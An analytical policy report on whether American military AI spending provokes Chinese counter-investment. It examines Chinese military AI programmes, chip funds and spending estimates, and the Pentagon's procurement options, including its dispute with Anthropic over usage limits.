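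The cases that support the provocation argument involved nuclear missiles or defence against them, which governments presented as matters of survival. Those that support the entrenchment argument involved general computing, which foreigners could see as ordinary research or business. This fits the expectation that rivals match weapons more readily than commercial technology. But six cases are too few to establish a rule, and several overlap. For example, the Soviet Union's economic weakness helps to explain both its dependence on IBM's designs and its interest in cheap countermeasures.

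Hindsight also affects which programmes people remember. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may fail in as many as 85 per cent of its attempts, and they observe that its directors leave Strategic Computing out when they list the agency's successes for Congress. A list of famous programmes will contain too many that worked and too many that frightened rivals, because histories of arms races seldom include American projects that rivals ignored.

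The largest difference from the present is the military's share of the market. Defence and space agencies bought every American integrated circuit in 1962, whereas even the Pentagon's full request for AI computing is small next to private investment in data centres. As late as the early 1990s, according to the US Department of Commerce, the federal government funded 75 per cent of American AI research, and over 80 per cent of that money came from the Pentagon. With that much of the market, the military could decide which technologies the country developed. It could still do so for classified systems and drones that have no civilian customers, but it has much less influence over frontier models.

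## How China has responded since 2014

Since 2014, China has reacted more clearly to American AI companies and chip controls than to the Pentagon's spending. Chinese officers studied the Pentagon's plans and cited them when arguing for military AI. But AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, seems to have impressed them at least as much, and Beijing had already begun several of the programmes that outsiders see as responses to the Pentagon. The evidence therefore only partly supports the argument that American military funding provokes China.

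### Four tests for counter-investment

Nobody can observe what China would have spent if the United States had spent less, so evidence of counter-investment has to be indirect. Four questions help find it.

| Question | Evidence of a reply | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: did the spending follow the American move? | A rise that begins afterwards | Both countries may be reacting to the same new technology |
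| Target: does it match or defeat what the Americans bought? | A similar system, or a countermeasure | A reply can take a very different form |
| Reason: do Chinese officials say so? | Papers or speeches that name the American programme | Officials exaggerate foreign threats to get money |
| Baseline: would it have happened anyway? | A break from earlier plans or growth rates | Plans are vague and budgets partly secret |

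The baseline question matters most because it restates the definition of counter-investment, but it is also the hardest to answer. Timing is most useful for ruling out programmes, since one that began before an American move can't be a reply to it. No single answer is enough to decide whether a programme was a reply. For example, the 863 Programme of 1986 looked very little like the American missile shield, but its timing and the scientists' letter to Deng both suggest it was a reply.

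A Chinese programme can also be only partly a response to an American move. If the move leads China to start the programme two years early, only what China spends in those two years counts as counter-investment.

### The Third Offset Strategy

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for technologies that would restore the American military advantage. His department called it the Third Offset Strategy. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger army in the 1950s, and on stealth aircraft, precision-guided missiles and the networks that connect them from the 1970s. The third strategy included machine learning, closer teamwork between soldiers and machines, and autonomous weapons. Officials later planned to spend about $18 billion on it over five years.

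The American strategy was itself a response to China and Russia. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, explains that American officials were worried about Chinese and Russian networks and about weapons that could keep American forces at a distance. Starting the account ten years earlier, rather than in 2014, could make China look like the first mover instead of the United States.

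Chinese writing on military AI grew quickly after Hagel's speech. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* analyses 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 whose titles contain the words for "intelligent" and "military". The first article urged China to hurry because of American progress, but few others followed until 2015. Ninety of the 140 mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. In 2017 Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), wrote that the Americans had released the strategy to widen the gap and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

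*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) reports that officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, feared a second "generational gap" because the PLA had already fallen behind when information technology changed warfare. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University argued that an army can catch up in machinery by replacing its equipment, but one that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because a war may come first.

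In her essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania concludes that the Third Offset "shaped" the priority the PLA gives to innovation. The articles support her account of why the PLA gives innovation priority, but they are weaker evidence about spending. Many of the writers worked for institutes and companies that stood to gain from a larger budget, and people who choose to write about military AI tend to believe in it. A few were sceptical, such as Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that hasty adoption would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The number of articles also rose around the time of China's national AI plan of 2017, so some writers were probably following their own government's lead.

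China has come closest to matching American work directly in drone swarms, in which many drones fly and act together. The American military flew 103 small drones together in October 2016. CETC showed a swarm of 67 the following month, then swarms of 119 in 2017 and 200 in May 2018. Kania warns that a swarm's size is a poor measure of how much the drones can do for themselves, even if the growing numbers look like a contest. A Chinese company, for example, has flown 1,374 drones in a display.

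An exhibit in China's military museum depicts a Chinese swarm attacking an aircraft carrier, a kind of ship the United States had relied on for decades before the Third Offset. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania traces this approach to the 1990s, when the PLA began to look for "trump card" weapons that would exploit American weaknesses. China would probably have developed swarms without the Third Offset. The Third Offset gave Chinese officers a stronger argument for AI and probably sped up some of the work, but there is no good way to estimate how much difference it made.

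### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China. Go began in China, and Chinese strategists have long compared it to war. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) connects the Wuzhen match with the Chinese military's growing interest in AI.

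Kania writes in *Battlefield Singularity* that the PLA's thinking about AI had been informed "not by war but rather by a game". Senior officers held seminars on AlphaGo's Go match, and the PLA's Joint Staff Department cited the match when calling for AI to support commanders' decisions. Of the 140 articles covered in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, the most cited explains how AlphaGo works and how an army could use the same methods.

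If AlphaGo was the main trigger for China's response, that weakens the critics' case that Pentagon money provokes China more than Google's does, because AlphaGo was not a weapon and came from Google's commercial laboratory, DeepMind. The Pentagon could then have cancelled the Third Offset without preventing much of the Chinese response.

In July 2017 China's government, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. One of the plan's six main tasks is military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into defence work and defence organisations into civilian work. The plan also calls for using AI in command decisions, war-gaming and weapons. Its target of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030 refers to the size of China's AI industry, not to public spending.

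American policy influenced the plan. In October 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, including a research strategy, and many Chinese strategists thought Washington was about to make AI a national priority. Analysts have since found strong similarities between the American strategy and the Chinese plan, in both overall goals and individual recommendations. Copying on that scale is good evidence that American policy shaped the plan's ideas, but weaker evidence of where the money came from. The American reports were also largely civilian.

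Beijing was already promoting AI for economic growth. Its Made in China 2025 policy, issued in May 2015, covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing. The same year, Li Yanhong, the head of the search company Baidu, lobbied for a state-backed "China Brain" project. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, and in August a national science plan gave priority to robotics and big data. These four steps came before the White House reports, and the first two before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In March 2017 the government put Baidu in charge of a new national laboratory for deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

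China would almost certainly have produced a national AI plan within a few years, whatever the United States did. The events of 2014 to 2016 probably made it come sooner and gave it a larger military component. Only these changes would count as counter-investment, and most of the American influence came from a company and a civilian office.

### Military-civil fusion in practice

Military-civil fusion is older than the Third Offset. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms factories to also make civilian goods. President Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, with more emphasis on how civilian industry could help the military, and Xi Jinping later made it central to his defence policy. Kania notes that Chinese officials studied how the Pentagon worked with American companies and universities. The policy imitates the American system, and it started too early to be a response to American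 spending on AI.

Outsiders have usually had to judge China's military-civil fusion policy by official speeches. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead examines who wins contracts. It covers 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looks closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two.

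| Supplier | Total value ($ million) | Average contract ($) |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 242.9 | 747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 100.8 | 170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 43.4 | 161,438 |

State-owned companies won about 63 per cent of the money. CETC won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company. But 243 of the 338 organisations were companies that reported no state ownership, and this group won the most contracts, 764. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and they often sell to civilian customers too. One of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts for products such as speech translation and decision-support software.

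These newer companies may not be independent of the state, because McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies say about their own ownership, and Chinese ownership can be very hard to trace. Newer companies won 61 per cent of the contracts where they were listed as bidders, almost the same share as state-owned ones. The true success rates must be lower, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders, and bids ranked fourth or lower aren't counted.

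The PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent (McFaul and colleagues give 16 per cent). A rise over one year doesn't show what caused it. McFaul and colleagues think it unclear whether military-civil fusion is responsible for the variety of suppliers. AI is a young industry, so any army buying it would have to deal with some young companies.

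### What the Chinese military asks for

The PLA's requests to suppliers give a better idea of its aims than its contract awards do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collects more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and concentrates on those for command, communications, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

Many of the requests would help China counter American advantages. The PLA wanted software that could recognise submarines from underwater sound, build three-dimensional images of small objects in the sea, and improve the aim of torpedoes. It also wanted to analyse underwater conditions worldwide, using satellite measurements of the sea's height and temperature. Water temperature affects how sound travels, so a navy that can predict it has a better chance of finding a submarine. In space, the PLA wanted to predict satellites' orbits,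 work out what equipment they carried, and interfere with their signals.

These requests do well on the target test, but the targets are mostly old. American submarines have been better than Chinese ones for decades and would seriously threaten a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China would want to find them even if the Pentagon had never bought an AI system. The requests therefore show that China responds to American military power, but they are much weaker evidence that another $46 billion for American data centres would lead China to spend more.

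The American connection is also partly the researchers' inference. Software that tracks fish can also track submarines, and Probasco and colleagues assume the sea-related requests had a military or security purpose because the PLA published them. In the space requests, the word they translate as "target" can mean any object that a sensor has detected. They did not count requests by purpose, because many were too vague or had several purposes, so the study does not show what share concerned the United States.

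Many of the PLA's requests had little to do with American spending. The PLA asked for tide and fog forecasts, translation from Ukrainian, and warnings of a new outbreak like COVID. One base security system needed more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and about 130 pairs of translation glasses. The PLA also asked for software to check phones for signs of gambling, and for portable equipment to make fake video and audio in Tibet. Probasco and colleagues also think the PLA wants AI to advise commanders partly because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgement, and a smaller Pentagon budget would not change that.

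Most of the projects were small and quick, often with deadlines of three to six months. The PLA could therefore start small experiments in response to an American programme before the Pentagon had signed many of its own contracts. But Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and they can't tell which experiments produced something units now use.

Chinese experts themselves have doubts about the country's progress in military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to describe the obstacles these experts see to developing and using it. An army can want a system for years without being able to make it work, so a long list of requests may indicate weakness as much as progress.

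### Chip controls and state funds

The strongest candidate for counter-investment is the third phase of China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, which Beijing created in May 2024, after the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. At 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion, the third phase was larger than the first two combined. It closely matches the American controls, since it invests in the chips and chip-making equipment that China finds hard to buy abroad. Chinese leaders also say openly that the country must stop depending on foreign suppliers for key technologies.

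It is less clear what China would have spent without the export controls. Beijing started the Big Fund in September 2014, eight years before the controls and two months before Hagel's speech. The first phase had about 139 billion yuan, and the second, in October 2019, had about 204 billion. The second phase came roughly five years after the first, so on that schedule a third was due in 2024 anyway.

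The size of the third phase gives a rough estimate of the extra spending. The second phase was 47 per cent larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have had about 300 billion yuan. It actually had about 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) more than that. This estimate may be too low, because the second phase followed American restrictions on two Chinese telecommunications companies, ZTE and Huawei, and may already have included some counter-investment. It may also be too high, because China's chip industry would have needed more capital as it grew. The trend is also based on only two earlier phases.

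In January 2025 the third phase of the Big Fund helped set up a separate AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The new fund was probably not a response to the limits on AI chip exports that Washington had announced only days earlier, because a fund of that size takes months to arrange.

In 2025, officials announced a still larger venture fund, which they hoped would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years. That total includes private money and averages about $7 billion a year, to be shared between AI and other fields such as quantum computing and hydrogen energy.

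China thus seems to have reacted more strongly to losing access to American chips than to the Pentagon's purchases of AI. A Chinese company that can't buy a chip has an immediate problem and a good reason to support a Chinese supplier, whereas a new American targeting system is a possible future danger. The two policies are connected, because Washington justifies the chip controls largely on military grounds. But a study that attributed Chinese counter-investment after 2022 to American defence spending would be wrong about the cause.

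### How much China spends

Published estimates of Chinese spending range from hundreds of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, mainly because they measure different things. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, from December 2026, includes several of them. The table below adds the value of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues found.

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Period | Source of the estimate |
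|---|---|---|---|
| Public military AI contracts with a stated price | $535.5 million | 2023 and 2024 | CSET |
| AI-related military systems and equipment | More than $1.6 billion a year | About 2020 | CSET |
| State funds' investments in AI companies | About $184 billion | 2000 to 2023 | Stanford University |
| All military equipment | $158 billion | 2024 | Long Term Strategy Group |
| All military spending | $336 billion | 2025 | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) |

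The $1.6 billion figure is the only estimate of China's total spending on military AI, and it predates the release of ChatGPT. It was well under 1 per cent of China's military spending at the time. The figure is out of date because the PLA has since bought much more software and many more drones.

The newer contracts can't replace the older estimate. Only 2,090 of the 2,857 notices give a price. If the others had the same average value, about $256,000, the total would be about $730 million, or roughly $370 million a year. That is less than a quarter of the older estimate, but it doesn't mean that spending has fallen, because the two studies define AI differently, some notices from early 2023 are missing, and secret contracts don't appear at all.

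The $184 billion figure is the one readers are most likely to misinterpret, because it covers 24 years and averages less than $8 billion a year. It also counts money invested in companies that work on AI, most of which have civilian customers, and some of the money was invested long before the Third Offset. The figure still matters for comparisons of private investment, because adding $8 billion to the $12.4 billion that private investors put into Chinese AI in 2025 would reduce the American advantage from 23 to one to about 14 to one. State investment has probably been above its long-run average in recent years, so the true ratio may be even lower.

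SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that the United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, nearly three times as much as China. But the Long Term Strategy Group, a consultancy in Washington, estimates that China has spent more than the United States on military equipment every year since 2022, including about $6 billion more in 2024. These estimates could both be right, because the United States spends much more on pay, upkeep and operations. However, the consultancy's estimate depends heavily on how it converts yuan into dollars.

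At the market exchange rate, a Chinese shipyard worker's wage looks very small in dollars, even though the worker may weld as much steel as an American. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity, a rate based on what money buys in each country. For the Chinese economy as a whole, using that rate roughly doubles the dollar value of a yuan. An equipment budget of $158 billion at purchasing power parity would be about $79 billion at the market rate, around half of what the Pentagon spent.

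The market rate understates how much labour, steel and construction China gets for its money. But a rate for the whole economy can overstate what it gets for military equipment, because that rate includes the prices of haircuts and restaurant meals, while a radar factory pays world prices for imported parts. Critics quoted by CBS News say that studies of this kind exaggerate Chinese spending. One critic, Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, called such threat inflation "a major problem" in 2022. The consultancy's founder, Jackie Deal, has worked under contract for the Pentagon. China's equipment budget probably buys considerably more than the market rate suggests, but it is uncertain whether it has overtaken the American one.

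Purchasing power parity is a reasonable way to adjust China's spending on AI software, because Chinese engineers cost less than American ones. But it could overstate how many advanced chips China can buy, because chips cost China at least as much as they cost the United States, and smuggled ones cost more.

### The newest plans and budgets

China's official military budget shows little sign of rising faster after large American increases, as it should if China were matching American defence spending. It has grown by between 6.6 and 8.1 per cent every year since 2016. Growth rose from 7 per cent in 2017 to 8.1 per cent in 2018, just after Congress had raised American defence spending by more than $60 billion. If the faster growth was entirely a response to that increase, it added about $1.8 billion to China's budget, or less than three cents for each extra American dollar.

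The steady official budget suggests that China's reaction, the l in Richardson's equations, is small for military spending as a whole. But one year is very weak evidence, and the official budget leaves out some military spending. The total could also stay steady while China moved money from tanks to AI.

The Long Term Strategy Group's figures suggest the same thing, although the consultancy uses them to argue for more American spending. It says that Chinese purchases sped up while American ones slowed. A rival that was simply matching the United States would have slowed too. The figures fit better with a country following its own timetable towards 2035 and mid-century, or one that saw a chance to get ahead.

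Chinese leaders set the main aims of their plan for 2026 to 2030 in October 2025, months before the Pentagon published its 2027 budget request. They again called for more AI in the economy and the armed forces. New Chinese military AI projects in 2027 may therefore be part of that plan rather than a response to the Pentagon's request.

There is little public sign so far that the American request has changed Chinese spending. Qi wrote in June 2026 that China has repeatedly said it doesn't seek an AI arms race, but that in reality neither country is willing to look weak. He was describing a general tendency and didn't name a Chinese programme that began in reply. China announces its military budget each March, so March 2027 will be its first chance to respond to whatever Congress decides. Even that budget will be limited evidence, because it gives no figure for AI.

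### Is China racing for the same goal?

Some analysts think American policy misjudges what China wants. They argue that American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, while Beijing mainly wants useful AI throughout its economy and government. In August 2025 the State Council published a policy called AI Plus, which aims for 70 per cent use of AI devices and software agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. If Beijing expected superintelligence to be decisive, it would probably have set targets for computing power or model ability instead.

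Military writers also tend to describe China as behind. According to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, they mostly discuss how to catch up with the United States, and some think that China also trails Israel and Russia in the practical use of AI. In *Battlefield Singularity*, however, Kania argues that the PLA hopes to overtake the American military by being first to a new way of fighting. Both can be right, because Kania gives more weight to senior officers, who announce ambitions, while many of the 140 articles are by engineers and academics, who have to explain the present gap.

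The main evidence against the "not racing" view comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder has said he wants to build artificial general intelligence. In 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years, and its chief executive spoke of working towards superintelligence. Chinese companies may therefore be racing without orders from Beijing, which could increase its support for them at any time.

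On balance, the view seems right about the government's present priorities, but it is much less certain to hold for future ones. It also applies mainly to frontier models. The requests for submarine detection show that the PLA is competing hard in areas where a very capable general model may not matter much. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, describes a possible outcome in which both militaries invest heavily and neither gains a decisive advantage.

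If China isn't racing towards superintelligence, a giant American training project might provoke the race that Rendall and colleagues want to avoid. The project would also be less urgent, because the United States would face little competition. Spending to protect submarines and satellites is easier to justify, since China is clearly trying to find and disrupt them.

### American reactions to Chinese spending

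American officials also cite China's military spending to argue for their own. In early December 2026, while Congress was debating the defence budget, President Trump wrote on social media that "China is spending over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies, on their Military". He gave no source for the figure. He added that the United States would be in a very precarious position without the $1.5 trillion he wanted.

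Even a very broad definition of military subsidies could not explain Trump's number, which is about 12 times SIPRI's estimate and 25 times the consultancy's figure for equipment. It would be around a fifth of China's economy and close to the entire main budget of its central and local governments, which pays for schools, hospitals, pensions and roads.

The four tests also apply to American spending. Trump gave China as the reason for his request, but the $4 trillion claim came too late to have prompted it, since he had been asking for $1.5 trillion for most of the year. Much of the money would also go to things the armed forces wanted anyway, such as ships. Trump used the $4 trillion figure to argue for a decision he had already made, and Chinese engineers who cite the Pentagon in their journals may often be doing the same.

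More careful claims can have a similar effect. The Long Term Strategy Group released its estimate during the same debate in Congress and said American forces would soon face a better-armed opponent. In 2021 the Pentagon's former software chief said China had already won the contest in AI. In the same years, Chinese military writers worried that the United States was pulling away. Each side had reason to emphasise the other's strengths, because a strong rival helps justify a larger budget.

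Some Americans are reacting to real Chinese programmes. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in ways to hide from and deceive the sensors the PLA wants. The advice is sensible if the sensors work. But the PLA asked for many of them because American submarines are hard to find, and making the submarines harder to find would give it a reason to ask for better sensors.

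## Choosing how to spend

A single national project is the only design for American AI spending that could add more than a few weeks to the lead in frontier models, but it is also the one most likely to alarm China. The other designs mostly affect how soon the armed forces get good AI and how much they depend on a few companies.

### Owning computers or buying a service

The Pentagon can build its own data centres or pay companies for the use of theirs. Buying has spread AI through the department quickly. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital intelligence officer, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week used GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk. Before the service opened, about 80,000 people in the department used AI. Someone who asks for an email summary counts as much in these figures as someone who replans a fleet's repairs.

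An owner also bears the cost when a computer goes out of date. If chips deliver 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year, as Berg and Ho assume, then in 2031 the department could replace a machine bought in 2027 for about 35 per cent of the original price (1 ÷ 1.3⁴). The owner pays for idle time too. In an invented example, a machine costs $350 million a year to buy and run, and a company would charge $600 million for a year of the same computing, billed by the hour. Owning saves the department money only if it keeps the machine busy more than 58 per cent of the time. A computer for war planning might be busy much less than that in peacetime, but the spare capacity could be vital in a war.

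Secrecy is a better reason than price to own computers. A department with its own cleared machines can run models from several companies on classified data, and no supplier can switch the machines off. But it still needs someone to train the next model. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes that the government is a large customer for technology it "cannot replicate" (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

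President Trump accepted that position in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. He told the security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to build their own where security or mission needs rule that out. He also asked for a plan within 90 days for secure computing centres and a test range for military AI, but the centres and the range depend on money from Congress.

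Buying AI from companies that also serve civilians may alarm rivals more over time than building a government data centre beside a military headquarters, even though the data centre looks like preparation for war and a contract with Google can look like a purchase of office software. Bego (2026) warns in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that close ties between AI companies and armed forces could deepen distrust between countries. If American soldiers plan operations with the same model that accountants use, a Chinese planner has less reason to treat that company's next data centre as civilian.

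The two approaches fail in different ways. A failing government data centre would have idle processors or year-old models. Under a failing service contract, many people would register but few would use the service regularly, or the supplier would withdraw a model while units still needed it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, including Anthropic. By February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over how the military could use Claude, the company's family of models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic said it had asked for two exceptions. It did not want Claude used in fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable, or for mass surveillance of Americans,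 which it considered a violation of their rights.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March. His department told certain contractors to remove Anthropic's products from some of their systems and from goods they delivered to the government, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and the military still used Claude to support operations there, CNBC reported.

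The Pentagon has not withdrawn the designation, and the courts have overturned only part of it. Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco rejected his use of one and found that he had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld his use of the other by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a security risk without intending harm. It cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers, and a possible operation that Anthropic said would have broken its terms of use.

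The ruling also implies that a model can be a risk even on a machine that the Pentagon owns and guards. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But the court thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

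Anthropic has challenged the ruling. On 20 November Emil Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes, and the public accounts don't show which description fits the contract under negotiation.

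The Pentagon argues that a commander can't plan an operation around software whose supplier might forbid its use halfway through, and that voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Anthropic argues that a manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails, and that "lawful" is a weak limit if the government interprets the law for itself. Nguyen wants Congress, rather than either side, to set limits that both would have to follow.

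The $200 million contract gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic. Investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November, so the contract was worth about 0.01 per cent of its value. The designation was a stronger threat because it also affected Anthropic's sales to defence contractors. A large AI company can refuse the military's conditions and keep most of its business, unlike a shipyard that depends on navy orders.

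The dispute did not reduce the American lead in frontier models, because Anthropic kept building them, but it may have reduced the military's lead in fielded systems. In CAISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at turning browser flaws into attacks. Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court in October to reconsider, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos as a sign of what it could lose by excluding Anthropic.

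The former officials also warned that AI companies would drop safeguards to avoid the same treatment, but nobody has shown that this is happening. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed terms with Google, xAI and six other technology companies for its classified systems, so it could at least find other suppliers. One company's refusal would therefore probably do little to reassure China about American autonomous weapons.

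Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy in the June memorandum. He ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable, weaken or change an AI system the military relies on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A growing list of exceptions would be a sign that the policy was failing, because it would mean agencies still needed the companies they were supposed to exclude.

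Trump also told the agencies to buy from several suppliers. This protects them better than a ban on suppliers switching systems off, because a contract can't ensure that a company's next model will be good. Horowitz, who reviewed the memorandum alongside Nguyen, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

### One national project or several companies

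In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" that was looser than the name suggests. It wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give those companies' orders the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. The companies could have kept competing, but part of their gain would have come at the expense of civilian buyers, who would have waited longer for chips.

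Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case for concentration in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to take charge of the most advanced AI work around 2027 or 2028, probably by partnering with AI companies as it does with aircraft manufacturers. He argued that private laboratories could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and that something as powerful as superintelligence belonged under a military chain of command. He also thought a long lead would let the United States slow down at dangerous moments to make its systems safe. Aschenbrenner has since started an investment fund that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in how much people expect from it.

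His argument about secrets is better than the argument for pooling chips. ChinaTalk estimates that today's gap would roughly double if Chinese developers could not follow the Americans. Pooling American chips would widen the gap by a similar amount, but by only about half as much if distillation continued. A project that pooled chips without keeping its secrets would therefore lose much of the benefit.

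Companies can improve their security without merging, so they can keep competing. In the June memorandum Trump told the security agencies to help willing companies vet their staff, test their defences, protect their data centres and stop distillation. This would probably protect secrets less well than one guarded site, because a company that sells a model to millions of people can't stop all of them from copying its answers. But it costs much less, and Chinese leaders have little reason to see better security at American companies as a threat.

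In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought concluded that concentrating work in a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because whoever ran it would have too much power. Competing companies limit one another's power, and a customer who distrusts one can switch to another. They also thought a merger might intensify the race with China, which could cancel some of the time the merger gained.

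A national project would also be hard to judge. While several companies compete, officials can compare their models every month and see which is falling behind. With only one project, they could mistake a poor result for the best anyone could have done. Their only outside comparison would be Chinese models, and the project would already have failed by the time those caught up. Strategic Computing had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since DARPA's favoured computer makers did well partly because DARPA bought their machines.

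Supporters of a single project can fairly answer that rival companies waste chips on training similar models, and that competition may push each of them to skip tests. If superintelligence is close, both problems could be enormous. But the Pentagon's present needs don't require a single project, and Trump's order calls for buying from several suppliers.

### Research or weapons

Spending on research into general AI methods contributes to a lead in frontier models, where rivals catch up within months, while spending on weapons contributes to a lead in fielded systems, which are harder to copy.

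Research on reliability may be the best value. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to prioritize work that makes AI dependable and controllable, and the planned test range would serve the same purpose. Commanders use tools they trust, so better testing could get AI into service sooner. If China copied the methods, the United States would lose little and might gain, because a Chinese drone that mistakes an airliner for a bomber endangers everyone nearby. But reliability also makes an autonomous weapon more effective, so Chinese officers are unlikely to find it reassuring.

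When buying weapons, the department can stockpile drones or pay for factories that could make them quickly. Drones become obsolete quickly because enemies learn to jam them, so a stockpile bought in 2027 could be half useless by 2030. Factories can switch to new designs. They also threaten a rival less, because a country needs weeks or months to turn spare capacity into an attack, and others can see it happening. But a war over Taiwan might end before the factories had delivered much, so the department needs some drones in stock. The right mixture depends on how long it expects a war to last.

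The companies most likely to build unfamiliar weapons still get very little of the money. Lackey, who has a stake in the matter, reports that new defence technology companies receive less than 1 per cent of the value of Pentagon contracts. This is consistent with Howell and colleagues' finding that conventional awards did not help small firms win wider military business.

Failed research can go unnoticed for years because the researchers still produce reports. A simple check is to count how many units use anything from a project two years after it ends. Failed weapons are easier to spot if the forces hold exercises in which an opposing team jams the drones and tries to fool them. If every drone finds its target, the exercise was probably a demonstration rather than a test.

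### Secrecy or announcement

Publishing spending plans helps attract suppliers, since companies won't build factories for orders they don't know about. It can also deter an enemy, who has to know about a weapon to fear it. Secrecy slows copying and makes the size of a programme harder to judge, which may calm a rival or lead it to assume the worst.

The 2027 request has so far produced the worst combination of results, with months of warning for China and very little gain for American forces, because Congress has not approved the money. China began its 863 Programme after the United States proposed a missile shield that was never built, so the warning is a real disadvantage even if the money never comes.

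American officials can't keep the budget secret, because Congress has to debate it and contractors have to bid, but they can choose how they talk about it. In the June memorandum Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in November Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". Language like that makes the prize sound bigger, and in the patent race models a bigger prize gives a close follower more reason to keep competing.

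A navy gains nothing by revealing how its software finds submarines, but it may gain from publishing the rules for when an autonomous weapon can fire, because a rival would then have less need to guess. The main American rules are in Pentagon directive 3000.09, which Trump told Hegseth to update within 90 days. Horowitz suggests that a revision could make the directive easier for the public to understand.

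Secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to learn whether the $2.4 billion for classified "AI-enabled deterrence" had bought anything useful, and the few who could find out would be unable to discuss it in public. If Congress approves that money, the members who can see the details will have to ask harder questions than usual.

### Allies and middle powers

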